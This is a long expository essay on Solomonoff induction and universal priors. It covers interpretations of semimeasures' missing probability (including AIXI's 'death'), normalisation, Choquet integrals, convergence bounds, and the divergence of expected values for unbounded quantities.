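*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the probability missing from a semimeasure as the probability that the sequence ends, so the quarter missing after 01 is the probability that it ends there. The paper applies this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a version of the universal prior. An agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions, so the paper calls the end of the sequence the agent's death.

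On this reading, the missing share of AIXI's predictions is its estimate of its own risk. Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, this share tends to zero along the sequence AIXI actually observes, whatever the real risk. For example, if the true environment has a 10% chance of ending at every step, each new observation is 10% less probable under the true hypothesis than under a rival that makes the same predictions except that it never ends. After 50 observations, the true hypothesis's weight relative to the rival has fallen by a factor of almost 200. Only an ending could count in favour of the true hypothesis, and no agent would be left to learn from it.

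Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. They suggest interpreting it as ignorance, because the world may continue after a program stops printing, and the program makes no predictions about what happens then. After 01, the probability of a 0 is then between 1/2 and 3/4, and that of a 1 is between 1/4 and 1/2, depending on how the missing 1/4 is divided between them. They describe this with a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does.

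The informal essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* gives further reasons to doubt the death reading. Under the universal prior, the sequence is most likely to end after strings with short descriptions, and many of these have nothing to do with an agent being destroyed. Conversely, AIXI could expect its hardware to be destroyed without expecting its observations to end, since it might predict a blank signal forever.

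Sterkenburg regards semimeasures primarily as a formal necessity, needed to work with a class that has a universal member. He also asks why a binary sequence shouldn't encode the end of the data if it can encode any prediction problem. For example, a source could signal the end by printing a special marker and repeating it forever.

Martin and colleagues use this construction to prove that death is equivalent to a permanent state with zero reward. This supports Sterkenburg's objection by showing that we can describe an ending without a semimeasure. But the marker's probability is L(x), a difference between rising estimates, and in general we cannot approximate it from below. A semimeasure avoids this problem by leaving that probability out. The theory therefore needs semimeasures, but this doesn't settle what a user should do with the missing quarter of the probability.

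### Solomonoff's normalisation

Solomonoff's own solution was to rescale the predictions at each step so that they add up to 1. The normalised prior gives the empty string probability 1, and for every string x and symbol a,

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa)/(M(x0) + M(x1)).

After 01, the four-program machine's predictions sum to 3/4. Dividing each by that sum gives 2/3 for a 0 and 1/3 for a 1, so a 0 is still twice as likely as a 1.

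Normalisation differs from removing the stalled programs in advance. After the single symbol 0, program 111 still has another symbol to print, so normalisation counts it, and the probability of a 1 is 1/2. The measure mixture has already left out program 111, so it gives 3/8 divided by 7/8, or 3/7. Normalisation excludes a program only once it has stopped printing, so nobody needs to know beforehand which programs will stall.

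The normalised prior is never smaller than M, so it keeps M's dominance, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it predicts computable sources just as well as M does. It can do better on some other sequences. They cite one in which every second symbol repeats the one before it, yet M's probability for the repeated symbol doesn't converge to 1. According to the informal essay, the normalised prior can learn to predict such symbols in a partly adversarial sequence. This favours treating the missing probability as unallocated, because the sequence continues, so probability reserved for an ending is wasted.

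However, the normalised prior is no longer lower semicomputable. If it were, it would be computable, because lower semicomputable probabilities that sum to exactly 1 are computable, and Putnam's argument rules out a computable prior with M's dominance. M_norm is only limit computable, even before we take any ratios. Sterkenburg therefore asks why, if limit computability is acceptable, we shouldn't use a mixture of all limit-computable measures instead. Wyeth and Hutter also see no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability.

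### Averages when probability is missing

These choices change a few numbers in next-symbol predictions, but they determine what we are averaging when we compute a mean. Suppose that after 01, a bet pays 4 dollars if the next symbol is 0 and 8 dollars if it is 1. Under the normalised prior, the mean payout is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 8, or about 5.33 dollars.

If the missing quarter is the probability that the sequence ends, we have to decide what the bet pays in that case. If it pays nothing, the mean is 1/2 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 4 dollars. The usual formula for AIXI likewise adds up only the rewards received before the end.

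This makes the choice of zero point matter. With ordinary probabilities, subtracting 10 dollars from every payoff lowers the mean by exactly 10. Here the payoffs become −6 and −2 and the mean becomes −3.50, a drop of only 7.50, because the ending still counts as zero. Martin and colleagues show that if rewards are between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids an action that leads to certain death, provided that some other action has positive value. If all the rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it is available.

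If the missing quarter means ignorance, each distribution in the credal set gives its own mean. Assigning the whole quarter to the symbol 0 gives 5 dollars, and assigning it to the symbol 1 gives 6. To get a single number, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the mean to probabilities that don't add up. For a quantity f that is never negative, it is

∫ f dν = the integral over b, from 0 to infinity, of ν(f ≥ b),

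where ν(f ≥ b) is the probability that the semimeasure ν gives to f being at least b. With an ordinary probability distribution, this is the ordinary mean. In the example, every continuation pays at least 4 dollars, so the probability is 1 for levels up to 4, missing quarter included. From 4 to 8, only the symbol 1 pays enough, and its probability is 1/4. The integral is 4 × 1 + 4 × 1/4 = 5 dollars.

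For bounded quantities, the Choquet integral always equals the lowest mean in the credal set. It places the missing probability on the worst possible continuation, so an agent that maximises the integral chooses the action whose lowest mean is highest.

Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 pays a reward of 1 at every step and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a discount factor of 2^(-t). Always choosing action 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. If an ending counts as zero, always choosing action 2 is worth

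2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

where one factor of 1/2 per step comes from the discount and the other from the chance of surviving. Action 1 is therefore better.

But Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral gives action 2 a higher value than this, because 0 is not a possible reward in the example. If 1 and 2 are the only rewards, the worst continuation after an apparent ending still gives a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 guarantees a total of 1, plus an extra 1 at each step for which the prediction holds, which adds 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. Its value is therefore 4/3, which makes it the better choice. Under normalisation the interaction never ends, and action 2 has a value of 2. The best action under the same semimeasure therefore depends on how we interpret the missing probability.

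If the smallest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation gives zero reward forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral then equals the standard value, which assigns zero reward after a sequence ends. They also show that if a utility function is non-negative and lower semicomputable, its Choquet integral under a lower semicomputable semimeasure is lower semicomputable too. This can fail if we choose other values for sequences that end, because we can't generally approximate the probability of an ending from below. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that a well-founded normalisation might be better.

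The Choquet integral is finite for any bounded quantity. For a non-negative quantity with no upper limit, it always exists but may be infinite. Assuming the worst about the missing probability does not change the probability that programs assign to large outcomes, and those outcomes can make the integral diverge.

For a quantity that can be negative, the definition adds a second integral over the levels below zero. Some programs print nothing, so some probability is missing before the first symbol. If the quantity has no lower limit, the worst-case rule can place this missing probability on outcomes where the quantity is as low as we like, so the second integral diverges however fast the other probabilities shrink.

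## What the predictor gets right: convergence theorems and simple sequences

Next-symbol predictions do not have this problem, because a probability cannot be wrong by more than 1. For these predictions, dominance limits M's total error, however long the sequence continues.

### The log-loss bound

The log loss of a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A predictor that gave this symbol a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one that gave it 1/8 loses 3 bits.

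A predictor's probability for a string is the product of its probabilities for the successive symbols, so its total loss is −log of the string's probability. For example, take the string 111 and our earlier mixture of a fair coin (weight 0.8) and a source that always emits 1 (weight 0.2). The mixture gives the three successive ones probabilities of 0.6, 2/3 and 3/4. The losses are 0.74, 0.58 and 0.42 bits, which add up to 1.74 bits. This equals −log 0.3, and 0.3 is the mixture's probability for 111.

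Now let ν be any hypothesis in the universal mixture, and let w be the fraction for which M(x) ≥ w × ν(x) on every string x. Taking −log of both sides gives

−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + log(1/w).

So M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most log(1/w) bits. In the small mixture, the source that always emits 1 has zero loss on a string of ones. Its weight is 0.2, so the mixture's total loss on that string is at most log 5, or about 2.32 bits, however long the string is.

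Sterkenburg calls this property optimality rather than reliability because it holds no matter where the data come from. The source may be uncomputable, or an adversary may choose each symbol after seeing the prediction. In either case, M does nearly as well as any hypothesis in the mixture, though it may predict badly if they all do.

A limit on the total does not guarantee that each kind of prediction improves. In the sequence from Leike and Hutter, every second symbol repeats the one before it, yet M's probability for the repeats doesn't converge to 1, so its total loss on them grows without limit. One computable hypothesis gives every repeat a probability of 1 and every other symbol a probability of 1/2, and M's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's by at most a constant. To offset its loss on the repeats, M must predict the other symbols better than a coin toss would.

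### Computable sequences

If a 1,000-bit program prints an infinite sequence, M gives every opening segment of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(-1000). M's total log loss on the sequence therefore never exceeds 1,000 bits.

We can turn each prediction into a guess by choosing the symbol with the higher probability. If the guess is wrong, M gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2 and so lost at least 1 bit. M therefore makes at most 1,000 wrong guesses on the whole infinite sequence. We can limit less serious errors the same way. M loses more than 0.152 bits whenever it gives the actual symbol a probability below 0.9, so this happens fewer than 6,600 times. On another universal machine, the program may need extra bits for translation, and each extra bit allows one more wrong guess.

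No predictor could do much better on all such sequences. For example, 2^1000 sequences consist of 1,000 arbitrary bits followed by endless zeros, and each has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits. Any method of guessing gets an average of 500 of the first 1,000 bits wrong across these sequences. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) refers to a counting argument showing that errors on the order of the source's complexity are unavoidable for most sources.

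The bound does not determine when the errors will happen. A short program can print zeros up to position 2^1000 and ones from then on, so M may predict correctly until the switch and then err. Hutter (2005) gives the same warning in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* for sources that involve chance, where the number of large errors is finite but the theorem does not determine when they occur.

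The bound can also be far too pessimistic once we have some data. In one of Hutter's examples, each symbol is a whole picture, and the source keeps repeating a picture that takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows up to a million errors, although two or three copies should be enough to reveal the pattern. He gives a second bound for the errors after the first n symbols, which replaces the complexity of the source with its complexity given the data so far, plus K(n). After the first picture, this is only a small constant. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov and Hutter, 2005) bounds future errors using a variant of complexity that can only decrease as the data grow, plus a term for how far the data depart from randomness.

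### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

If the source involves chance, even someone who knows it perfectly will make wrong guesses. We can still ask whether M's probabilities approach the true ones. Let μ be a computable source of 0s and 1s, and let eₜ be the difference between M's probability and μ's probability that symbol t is a 0, given the earlier symbols. Solomonoff's theorem is that

E[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

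where E is the expectation under μ, ln is the natural logarithm, and w is the fraction with which M dominates μ.

*On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) states the bound with this constant. Since w is 2^(-K(μ)) up to a constant factor, the bound is about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant. Hutter's version has 0.69 instead of 0.35 because it adds the squared errors for both symbols. Those two errors are equal when each predictor's probabilities sum to 1, so the versions then agree.

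The theorem's expectation is an average over the sequences that the true source μ might produce, weighted by their probabilities under μ. An average under M would instead weight the sequences by the programs that print them. Someone who uses M without knowing μ can't calculate the theorem's expectation, and the theorem doesn't imply that averages under M are finite.

The proof begins with the log-loss bound. At each step, we compare M's expected log loss with that of a predictor who knows μ, using natural logarithms. M's expected loss is never the smaller of the two. By dominance, the differences over the first n steps add up to

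E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))] ≤ ln(1/w),

where x is the string of the first n symbols. We then need an inequality between log loss and squared error. If the true probability of a 0 is p and the predicted one is q, then

(p − q)² ≤ ½ × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

If M's two probabilities sum to 1, the expression in square brackets is M's expected extra loss at that step. If they sum to less than 1, the extra loss is larger, so the inequality still holds. Adding up all the steps gives ½ ln(1/w).

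For a fair coin with a 20-bit code, the expected sum of squared errors is at most ½ × 20 × 0.693 = 6.93. Each error of more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors in an infinite series of tosses is less than 693.

If the expected total is finite, then with probability 1 the total is finite and the errors shrink to zero. Hutter and Muchnik show that a total far above the limit is also very unlikely. They use the Hellinger distance, which is the sum, over all symbols, of the squared difference between the square roots of the true and predicted probabilities. The probability that these distances, added up over time, exceed ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(-c/2), which is less than 1% for c = 10.

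Hutter derives a similar guarantee for decisions, provided that the loss from each is between 0 and 1. If someone minimises expected loss using the mixture's probabilities, the square root of their total expected loss exceeds the square root of the lowest possible total by at most √(2 ln(1/w)). Suppose a source with a 20-bit code emits 1 three quarters of the time, and each wrong guess adds a loss of 1. Over a million symbols, the best policy is always to guess 1, with 250,000 expected errors. Someone using the mixture can expect at most about 255,300. The guarantee needs a limit on the loss from each decision, because without one a tiny error in a probability could lead to any amount of extra loss.

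M also predicts well on some uncomputable sources, such as a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. Laplace's rule of succession is a computable hypothesis in the mixture, so M loses at most a constant more than Laplace's rule on every sequence. Over n tosses of the coin, Laplace's rule loses in expectation only about ½ ln n, plus a constant, more than someone who knows the bias. Hutter shows that the same bound therefore holds for M with a larger constant, so M's extra loss per toss shrinks to zero.

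However, M can overestimate a rare event's probability by an ever larger factor, even while the difference from the true probability shrinks to zero. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, a source emits a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³). With probability 0.45, it emits only zeros. On that sequence, M's probability for a 1 at step n is at least a fixed multiple of 1/n², so the ratio of M's probability to the true one grows at least in proportion to n. This overestimate hardly affects the next guess, but it could greatly affect the average of a payoff that increases with n.

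### A long run of ones

The same slow decline appears when every symbol so far has been a 1. A short program prints ones forever, so M's probability for another 1 tends to 1. According to Hutter, the probability of a 0 after n ones, M(0 | 1ⁿ), equals 2^(-K(n)) up to a constant factor.

The lower bound comes from a program that prints n ones and then a 0. It consists of fixed instructions followed by the shortest program for n, so its length is K(n) plus a constant. M(1ⁿ0) is therefore at least a constant fraction of 2^(-K(n)). The predicted probability of a 0 after n ones is M(1ⁿ0) divided by M(1ⁿ). Since M(1ⁿ) is at most 1, this probability is at least M(1ⁿ0).

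For the upper bound, consider the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. None is a prefix of another, so M's values for them sum to at most 1. Giving each whole number n the value M(1ⁿ0) is therefore a lower semicomputable assignment of probability, and m dominates every such assignment. So M(1ⁿ0) is at most a constant times m(n) and, by the coding theorem, at most a constant times 2^(-K(n)). Dividing by M(1ⁿ) changes only the constant, because the program for endless ones keeps M(1ⁿ) above a fixed positive level.

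Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) instead. Hutter reports that Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises, or 1,826,213 days, and got a probability of 1/1,826,215 that the sun would not rise the next day. For most n, 2^(-K(n)) is at most 1/n, so M's probability is usually no higher than Laplace's, apart from a constant factor.

But Laplace's probability falls smoothly as n grows, while M's jumps up whenever n has a short description. If n = 2^k, a program can compute n from k with a fixed set of instructions, and describing k takes at most about 2 log k bits. The probability of a 0 after 2^k ones is therefore at least a fixed multiple of 1/k². After 2^1000 ones, Laplace's rule gives about 10^(-301), but M gives at least a fixed multiple of one in a million. When the number of ones is a typical number of about that size, M's probability is again as tiny as Laplace's.

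These jumps get smaller, but no computable function f that shrinks to zero can stay above 2^(-K(n)) for every n. Because f is computable and shrinks to zero, a program can take any k and find the first n with f(n) below 2^(-k). This n has a description of about 2 log k bits, plus a constant. For large k, that is much shorter than k bits, so 2^(-K(n)) is larger than 2^(-k), and therefore larger than f(n).

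The probabilities that M gives to a 0 after n ones, summed over all n, have a finite total. Laplace's sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite. The two predictors therefore give different probabilities that the ones will continue forever. Under Laplace's rule, the probability of k more ones after n ones is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After a million ones, the probability of another million is about one half. The probability that the ones never end is zero, however many have been seen. Under M, M(1ⁿ) falls towards a positive limit c as n grows, so the probability that the ones continue forever is c/M(1ⁿ), which tends to 1.

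Hutter counts this as a solution to an old problem about confirming universal laws, such as the law that all ravens are black, but he also shows that a much simpler prior is enough. This prior gives half its weight to the hypothesis that every symbol is 1 and half to Laplace's rule. After n ones, it assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to all later symbols being 1, and 1/(n + 2)² to the next symbol being 0. So we can confirm a universal law without a universal machine, as long as the law has a positive prior weight. The probability of an exception also falls faster than under Solomonoff's prior, and without jumps.

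Hutter calls numbers such as 2^20 "magic" because M assigns a higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day 2^20 than on a comparable random day. He admits this looks odd, but points out that people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000 and that the number of cells in an early embryo doubles at each stage. He notes that we rarely know exactly when a sequence began, and that averaging over possible starting points smooths out the jumps. The examples are a weak defence because, as he concedes, nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates.

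### Early predictions depend on the machine

All these results leave constants unspecified, and for short sequences the constants can matter more than the data. Hutter acknowledges that predictions for sequences shorter than a typical translation program can be arbitrary. For example, the earlier machine V runs an ordinary universal machine U unless the first bit is 0. Suppose a first bit of 0 now makes V print 1,000 ones and then zeros forever.

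Suppose U's prior gives a probability of 0.1 to a string of 1,000 ones and almost the same to 1,001 ones. V's prior gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 to the first string, but only 0.05 to the second. After 1,000 ones, U's probability for another 1 is almost 1, while V's is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09.

V's total log loss is still never more than 1 bit above U's, because V's prior is at least half of U's on every string. After 1,001 ones, U has lost 3.3 bits and V 4.3. V lost less than U on the first 1,000 ones, but then lost about 3.5 bits on the 1,001st. So a predictor can satisfy the log-loss bound and still make a confident error at whatever moment the machine's designer chooses.

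Hutter answers this by putting all our background knowledge in front of the new data. This makes the string long, so the predicted continuation should depend much less on which "reasonable" machine we use. But this only helps if we can exclude machines like V on other grounds, because for any body of background knowledge, someone can design a machine whose prior gives a high probability to that knowledge followed by a strange continuation.

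### Failure on individual random sequences

Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions, as long as their total probability under μ is zero. It does not settle whether all the exceptions are atypical sequences, such as an endless run of heads from a fair coin. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to separate typical sequences from atypical ones. A sequence is random for μ in this sense if M's probability for its opening segments never exceeds μ's by more than some constant factor. Such sequences pass every effective statistical test, including the law of large numbers, and together they have probability 1 under μ.

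Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal prior and a sequence, random for μ, on which the prior's predictions do not converge to μ's. They report that two earlier works contain erroneous proofs that convergence holds on every random sequence. They leave open whether it does for some other universal prior.

Convergence on all random sequences is possible if we give up universality. Hutter and Muchnik prove it for a mixture of all computable measures, which is not computable, and for a lower semicomputable mixture called W. But W does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so it lacks the defining property of M.

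This failure has little practical effect on someone predicting a computable source, because the exceptional sequences have probability zero. But even if we knew that a particular sequence was random for μ, that alone would not guarantee that an arbitrary universal prior converges on it.

### Computable approximations and Neth's dilemma

Neth's dilemma arises because actual predictions require a computable approximation of M, and such approximations lose the convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine acceptable. Different approximations can also fail on different computable sequences.

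For example, Laplace's rule stays close to one half on the sequence 101010…. Suppose a second predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the program for 101010…. On this sequence, its probabilities for the actual symbols tend to 1, so the two predictors never converge. The second predictor gives the sequence a probability of at least one half from the outset, so it gives at least that probability to the disagreement. Both predictors are computable, and the convergence theorems for M give no reason to prefer either one.

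One reply is to accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Each would then give probability one to its predictions converging with those of the others, but they would all give probability zero to some of the same computable sequences. Choosing these sequences in advance requires assumptions about the world that go beyond computability, and Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

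A second reply is that M is a person's real prior and the approximations are tools for reporting it. Two approximations can then disagree without making the prior less objective. This reply works only if a person can hold an uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that a physical agent can, because such an agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable one.

Hutter describes M as a "gold standard" that practitioners should aim at but can only approximate crudely. He lists approximations, including the minimum description length principle and ordinary file compressors, and reports successful applications. Success on particular problems doesn't mean that these methods converge on every computable source, as M does.

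A more modest defence relies on the log-loss bound, which Sterkenburg proves for mixtures of any countable list of hypotheses. An equal-weight mixture of a million computable predictors is itself computable, and on every sequence its total log loss is at most log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, more than that of the best predictor on the list. Subjective Bayesians can accept this guarantee because they already regard the choice of hypotheses and weights as an assumption, but defenders of a universal prior would have to give up the claim that the list covers every computable pattern.

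## Why the average of an unbounded quantity diverges

The guarantees for next-symbol predictions limit errors in probabilities, but an average also depends on how large the outcomes are. Short programs can output some enormous numbers, so under a universal prior the probabilities of large outcomes shrink far more slowly than the outcomes grow.

The divergence is easiest to see for whole numbers and the discrete universal distribution m. The mean of a number drawn from m is the sum of n × m(n) over all n. The values of m add up to less than 1, but dividing them by their total would only multiply the mean by a constant, so it can't make an infinite mean finite.

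### Large numbers with short programs

The numbers 2^(2^k) for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on begin 4, 16, 256, 65,536, and each is the square of the one before. A program for 2^(2^k) consists of c bits of instructions for computing the double power, which are the same for every k, followed by k itself.

We have to write k in a form that marks its own end. The Elias delta code does this in about log k + 2 log log k bits, with logarithms to base 2. It uses 5 bits for k = 7, 8 bits for k = 10 and 16 bits for k = 1,000. If the code for k has ℓ(k) bits, the whole program has c + ℓ(k) bits, so m(2^(2^k)) is at least 2^(-c-ℓ(k)). The term for this number in the mean is therefore at least

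2^(2^k) × 2^(-c-ℓ(k)) = 2^(2^k − c − ℓ(k)).

The table gives this lower limit for instructions of 100 bits and of 1,000 bits.

| k | Number | Code for k | Term, c = 100 | Term, c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2^32 | 5 bits | 2^(-73) | 2^(-973) |
| 6 | 2^64 | 5 bits | 2^(-41) | 2^(-941) |
| 7 | 2^128 | 5 bits | 2^23 | 2^(-877) |
| 8 | 2^256 | 8 bits | 2^148 | 2^(-752) |
| 9 | 2^512 | 8 bits | 2^404 | 2^(-496) |
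| 10 | 2^1024 | 8 bits | 2^916 | 2^16 |
| 11 | 2^2048 | 8 bits | 2^1940 | 2^1040 |

With 100 bits of instructions, the limit first exceeds 1 at k = 7. The number 2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38 and its probability is at least 2^(-105), or about 2.5 × 10^(-32), so this term adds at least 2^23, or about 8.4 million, to the mean. The later terms are larger, so the sum is infinite.

With 1,000 bits of instructions, every probability limit is smaller by a factor of 2^900, a number with 271 digits. Yet the crossing only moves from k = 7 to k = 10, where the term is at least 2^16, or 65,536. A different universal machine can change c and so postpone the crossing, but can't prevent it, because the exponent 2^k doubles each time k increases by 1, while the code for k grows by only one or a few bits each time k doubles.

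In the St Petersburg game, a payoff of 2^128 dollars has probability 2^(-128), and every possible payoff adds 1 dollar to the mean. Under Solomonoff induction, the same outcome is at least 2^23 times as probable, and the amounts that the numbers 2^(2^k) add to the mean grow without limit as k increases.

### Slowly growing quantities

We can give the St Petersburg game a finite mean by measuring each payoff on a scale that grows more slowly. The base-2 logarithm of a payoff of 2^k dollars is k, and the mean of k is 2. The mean under m still diverges, even on a scale that grows as slowly as log log n.

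If n = 2^(2^k), then log log n = k, and k can be large and still have a short program. If k = 2^(2^j), a program can compute n from j with a few more fixed instructions. Suppose the instructions still take 100 bits. For j = 7, log log n is then 2^128, and the probability of n is at least 2^(-105). The term is again at least 2^23, and the table still applies with j in place of k.

The same method works for any unbounded quantity f that we can compute. A program takes j and searches through the whole numbers until it finds one where f is at least 2^(2^j), which must exist because f has no upper limit. The program's length is a fixed number of bits plus the code for j. If f grows slowly, the program has to search further and so runs for longer, but m doesn't depend on running time.

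The search doesn't require f to be computable. It also works if f is lower semicomputable, meaning that a program can eventually confirm any true statement that f exceeds a given amount for a given number. We can run the rising estimates of f for all numbers in parallel and stop when one reaches the target. The estimates never fall, so the true value is at least that high.

*Notes on Sum-Tests and Independence Tests* (Bauwens and Terwijn, 2009) turns this search into a probability distribution, giving a computable St Petersburg game designed for f. At each step s = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the construction finds an unused number n where f(n) is at least 2^s and gives it probability 2^(-s). All other numbers get probability zero. The probabilities sum to 1, and each chosen number adds at least 1 to the mean of f, so the mean is infinite.

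By dominance, m gives each outcome of this game at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the game gives it, so the mean under m is infinite too. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) makes the same point about the original game: under the standard rules, a one-half chance of playing it has the same expected value, positive infinity, as playing it for certain. The same is true of a 2^(-1000) chance. A quantity can have a finite mean under m only if it has a finite mean under every computable distribution, and the construction shows that no unbounded lower semicomputable quantity does.

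### A proof from dominance

There is also a short proof that involves no search. Suppose that f is lower semicomputable and never negative, and that its mean under m is finite. Choose a whole number d at least as large as the mean, and define

r(n) = f(n) × m(n)/d.

The values of r sum to at most 1, because the sum of f(n) × m(n) is at most d. The function r is also lower semicomputable, because we have nonnegative, rising estimates of f(n) and m(n), and the products of these estimates rise to f(n) × m(n).

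So r is a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and m dominates it. For some positive fraction w,

m(n) ≥ w × r(n) = w × f(n) × m(n)/d for every n.

Since m(n) is never zero, dividing both sides by it gives f(n) ≤ d/w for every n, so f is bounded. An unbounded lower semicomputable quantity that is never negative therefore has an infinite mean.

The proof requires only that a suitable d exists, even if its value is unknown. The only property of m it uses is dominance, so the result holds for every universal machine and every way of weighting the hypotheses in a universal mixture. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, De Blanc (2007) used extremely fast-growing numbers to prove a similar result for an agent in an unknown computable environment. In that setting, a computable utility function has convergent expectations if and only if it is bounded.

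The outcomes that cause the divergence don't have to be special numbers such as 2^(2^k). Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, uses the scaling argument to show that the mean length of a halting program is infinite when its bits come from fair coin tosses and inputs that never halt count as zero. The mean is still infinite if we count only programs whose outputs belong to some infinite set that a program can list, such as the primes. The logarithm of the program's length also has an infinite mean.

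The universal prior for sequences, M, has the same problem. The probability that a sequence has exactly n ones before its first 0 is M(1ⁿ0), which we found equals m(n) up to a constant factor. Before any data arrive, the expected number of ones before the first 0 is therefore infinite, and so is the expected value of log log n.

Laplace's rule of succession gives this outcome a probability of 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The mean of n is infinite under this rule too, but the mean of log(n + 1) is only about 1.14. Bauwens and Terwijn note that for every computable semimeasure, some computable quantity grows without limit but has a finite mean. No such quantity exists for m, because m dominates all computable distributions.

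### Quantities with no limit in either direction

Now suppose a computable quantity is unbounded above and below. For example, let outcome n be worth n dollars if n is even and −n dollars if n is odd. To find the mean, we have to add up the gains and losses separately.

If we count every loss as zero, the gains form a computable quantity that is never negative and has no upper limit. Their mean is infinite by the dominance proof, and so is the mean size of the losses. The expectation is therefore infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

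In the two-sided St Petersburg game, we could get a number by choosing an order for the terms, but here no order gives a finite answer. A series can converge only if its terms shrink to zero. By the search argument, infinitely many terms here are at least 1 and infinitely many are at most −1, and reordering them doesn't change their size. This holds for every computable quantity unbounded in both directions, including those that grow as slowly as log log n.

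If the quantity is bounded below but unbounded above, its mean is positive infinity. To show this, we can add a constant that makes the quantity non-negative, apply the proof, and subtract the constant's finite contribution. If the quantity is bounded above but unbounded below, its mean is negative infinity.

### Sumtests and the exceptions

Some unbounded quantities have finite means under m, but none of them is lower semicomputable. Most of what we know about them comes from the theory of statistical tests.

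A sumtest for a distribution P is a nonnegative function f for which the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all x is at most 1. Gács's non-profit casino could offer exactly these functions as payoffs for a 1-dollar game. A large payoff is evidence against P, because if P is correct, the probability that f(x) is at least k is at most 1/k.

For example, let P assign equal probabilities to all strings of 100 bits, so that a string of 100 zeros has probability 2^(-100). If m gives that string 2^(-40), the ratio m(x)/P(x) is 2^60, which is overwhelming evidence that the string did not come from fair coin tosses. For every computable P that gives every outcome a positive probability, this ratio is a universal lower semicomputable test, meaning that no other lower semicomputable test exceeds it by more than a constant factor.

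If P is m itself, the ratio is always 1. Bauwens and Terwijn prove that every lower semicomputable sumtest for m is bounded, so no such test can give arbitrarily strong evidence that an outcome did not come from m. Gács (2003) calls a measure neutral if the universal test for it never exceeds 1, and m is nearly neutral. The boundedness of these sumtests also makes the averages diverge. If an unbounded quantity had a finite mean under m, we could scale it down to an unbounded sumtest, which would contradict Bauwens and Terwijn's result.

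But Bauwens and Terwijn also construct an unbounded sumtest for m that we can approximate from above. In a slightly simplified version, let xᵢ be, for each i, the smallest number such that m gives xᵢ and all larger numbers a total probability of at most 2^(-i). Such a number exists because the values of m have a finite sum. The test t(n) is then the largest i for which xᵢ is at most n.

The function t never decreases and has no upper limit. The probability that t is at least i is at most 2^(-i). The mean of a whole-number quantity is the sum, over i = 1, 2, 3, …, of the probability that it is at least i, so the mean of t is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

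Early estimates of m are too low, so they underestimate the tails, place each xᵢ too early, and overestimate t(n). As the estimates of m rise, the xᵢ move outwards and the estimate of t(n) falls until it reaches the right value, but no program can determine when it has stopped falling. A program searching for an outcome where t is at least 20 can therefore never confirm that it has found one, so the argument for divergence fails.

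The function t grows very slowly. If the instructions take 100 bits, the number 2^(2^1000) has a program of 116 bits, so its probability is at least 2^(-116) and t is at most 116 there, while log log n is 1,000. t can't stay above any unbounded computable function, because that function would then have a finite mean as well.

Slow growth does not separate the exceptions from other quantities, however. *Upper-semicomputable sumtests for lower semicomputable semimeasures* (Bauwens, 2013) studies exceptions that can rise and fall from one outcome to the next. For a string x of |x| bits, a sumtest for m that we can approximate from above is at most a constant times |x| × (log |x|)². This limit is nearly the best possible, because one of these sumtests is at least a constant times |x|/(log |x|)⁵ on at least one string of each sufficiently large length.

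Suppose x is the binary form of a number near 2^(2^40), which has about a trillion bits. Apart from the constant, Bauwens's sumtest can be as large as 10,700 on a string of this length, while log log n is only 40. Yet the sumtest has a finite mean and log log n has an infinite one. Whether the mean is finite depends on which outcomes have the large values. A finite mean A under m requires f(x) to be at most A/m(x), so f can be large only where m is small. The function log log n is large on many numbers with short programs. Bauwens and Terwijn show that on the numbers 2^(2^k), any sumtest for m, even one that no program can approximate, is at most k² for all but finitely many k.

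Bauwens calls strings with large values "exotic". If we can approximate a sumtest f from above, then a machine that can look up the answer to any halting problem has a program for x that is shorter than the shortest ordinary program by at least log f(x) bits, minus a constant that depends on the test. For a value of 1,000, the difference is at least about 10 bits, minus the constant. A string with a large value must therefore contain information about which programs halt, and Bauwens considers such strings unlikely to arise in a statistical experiment.

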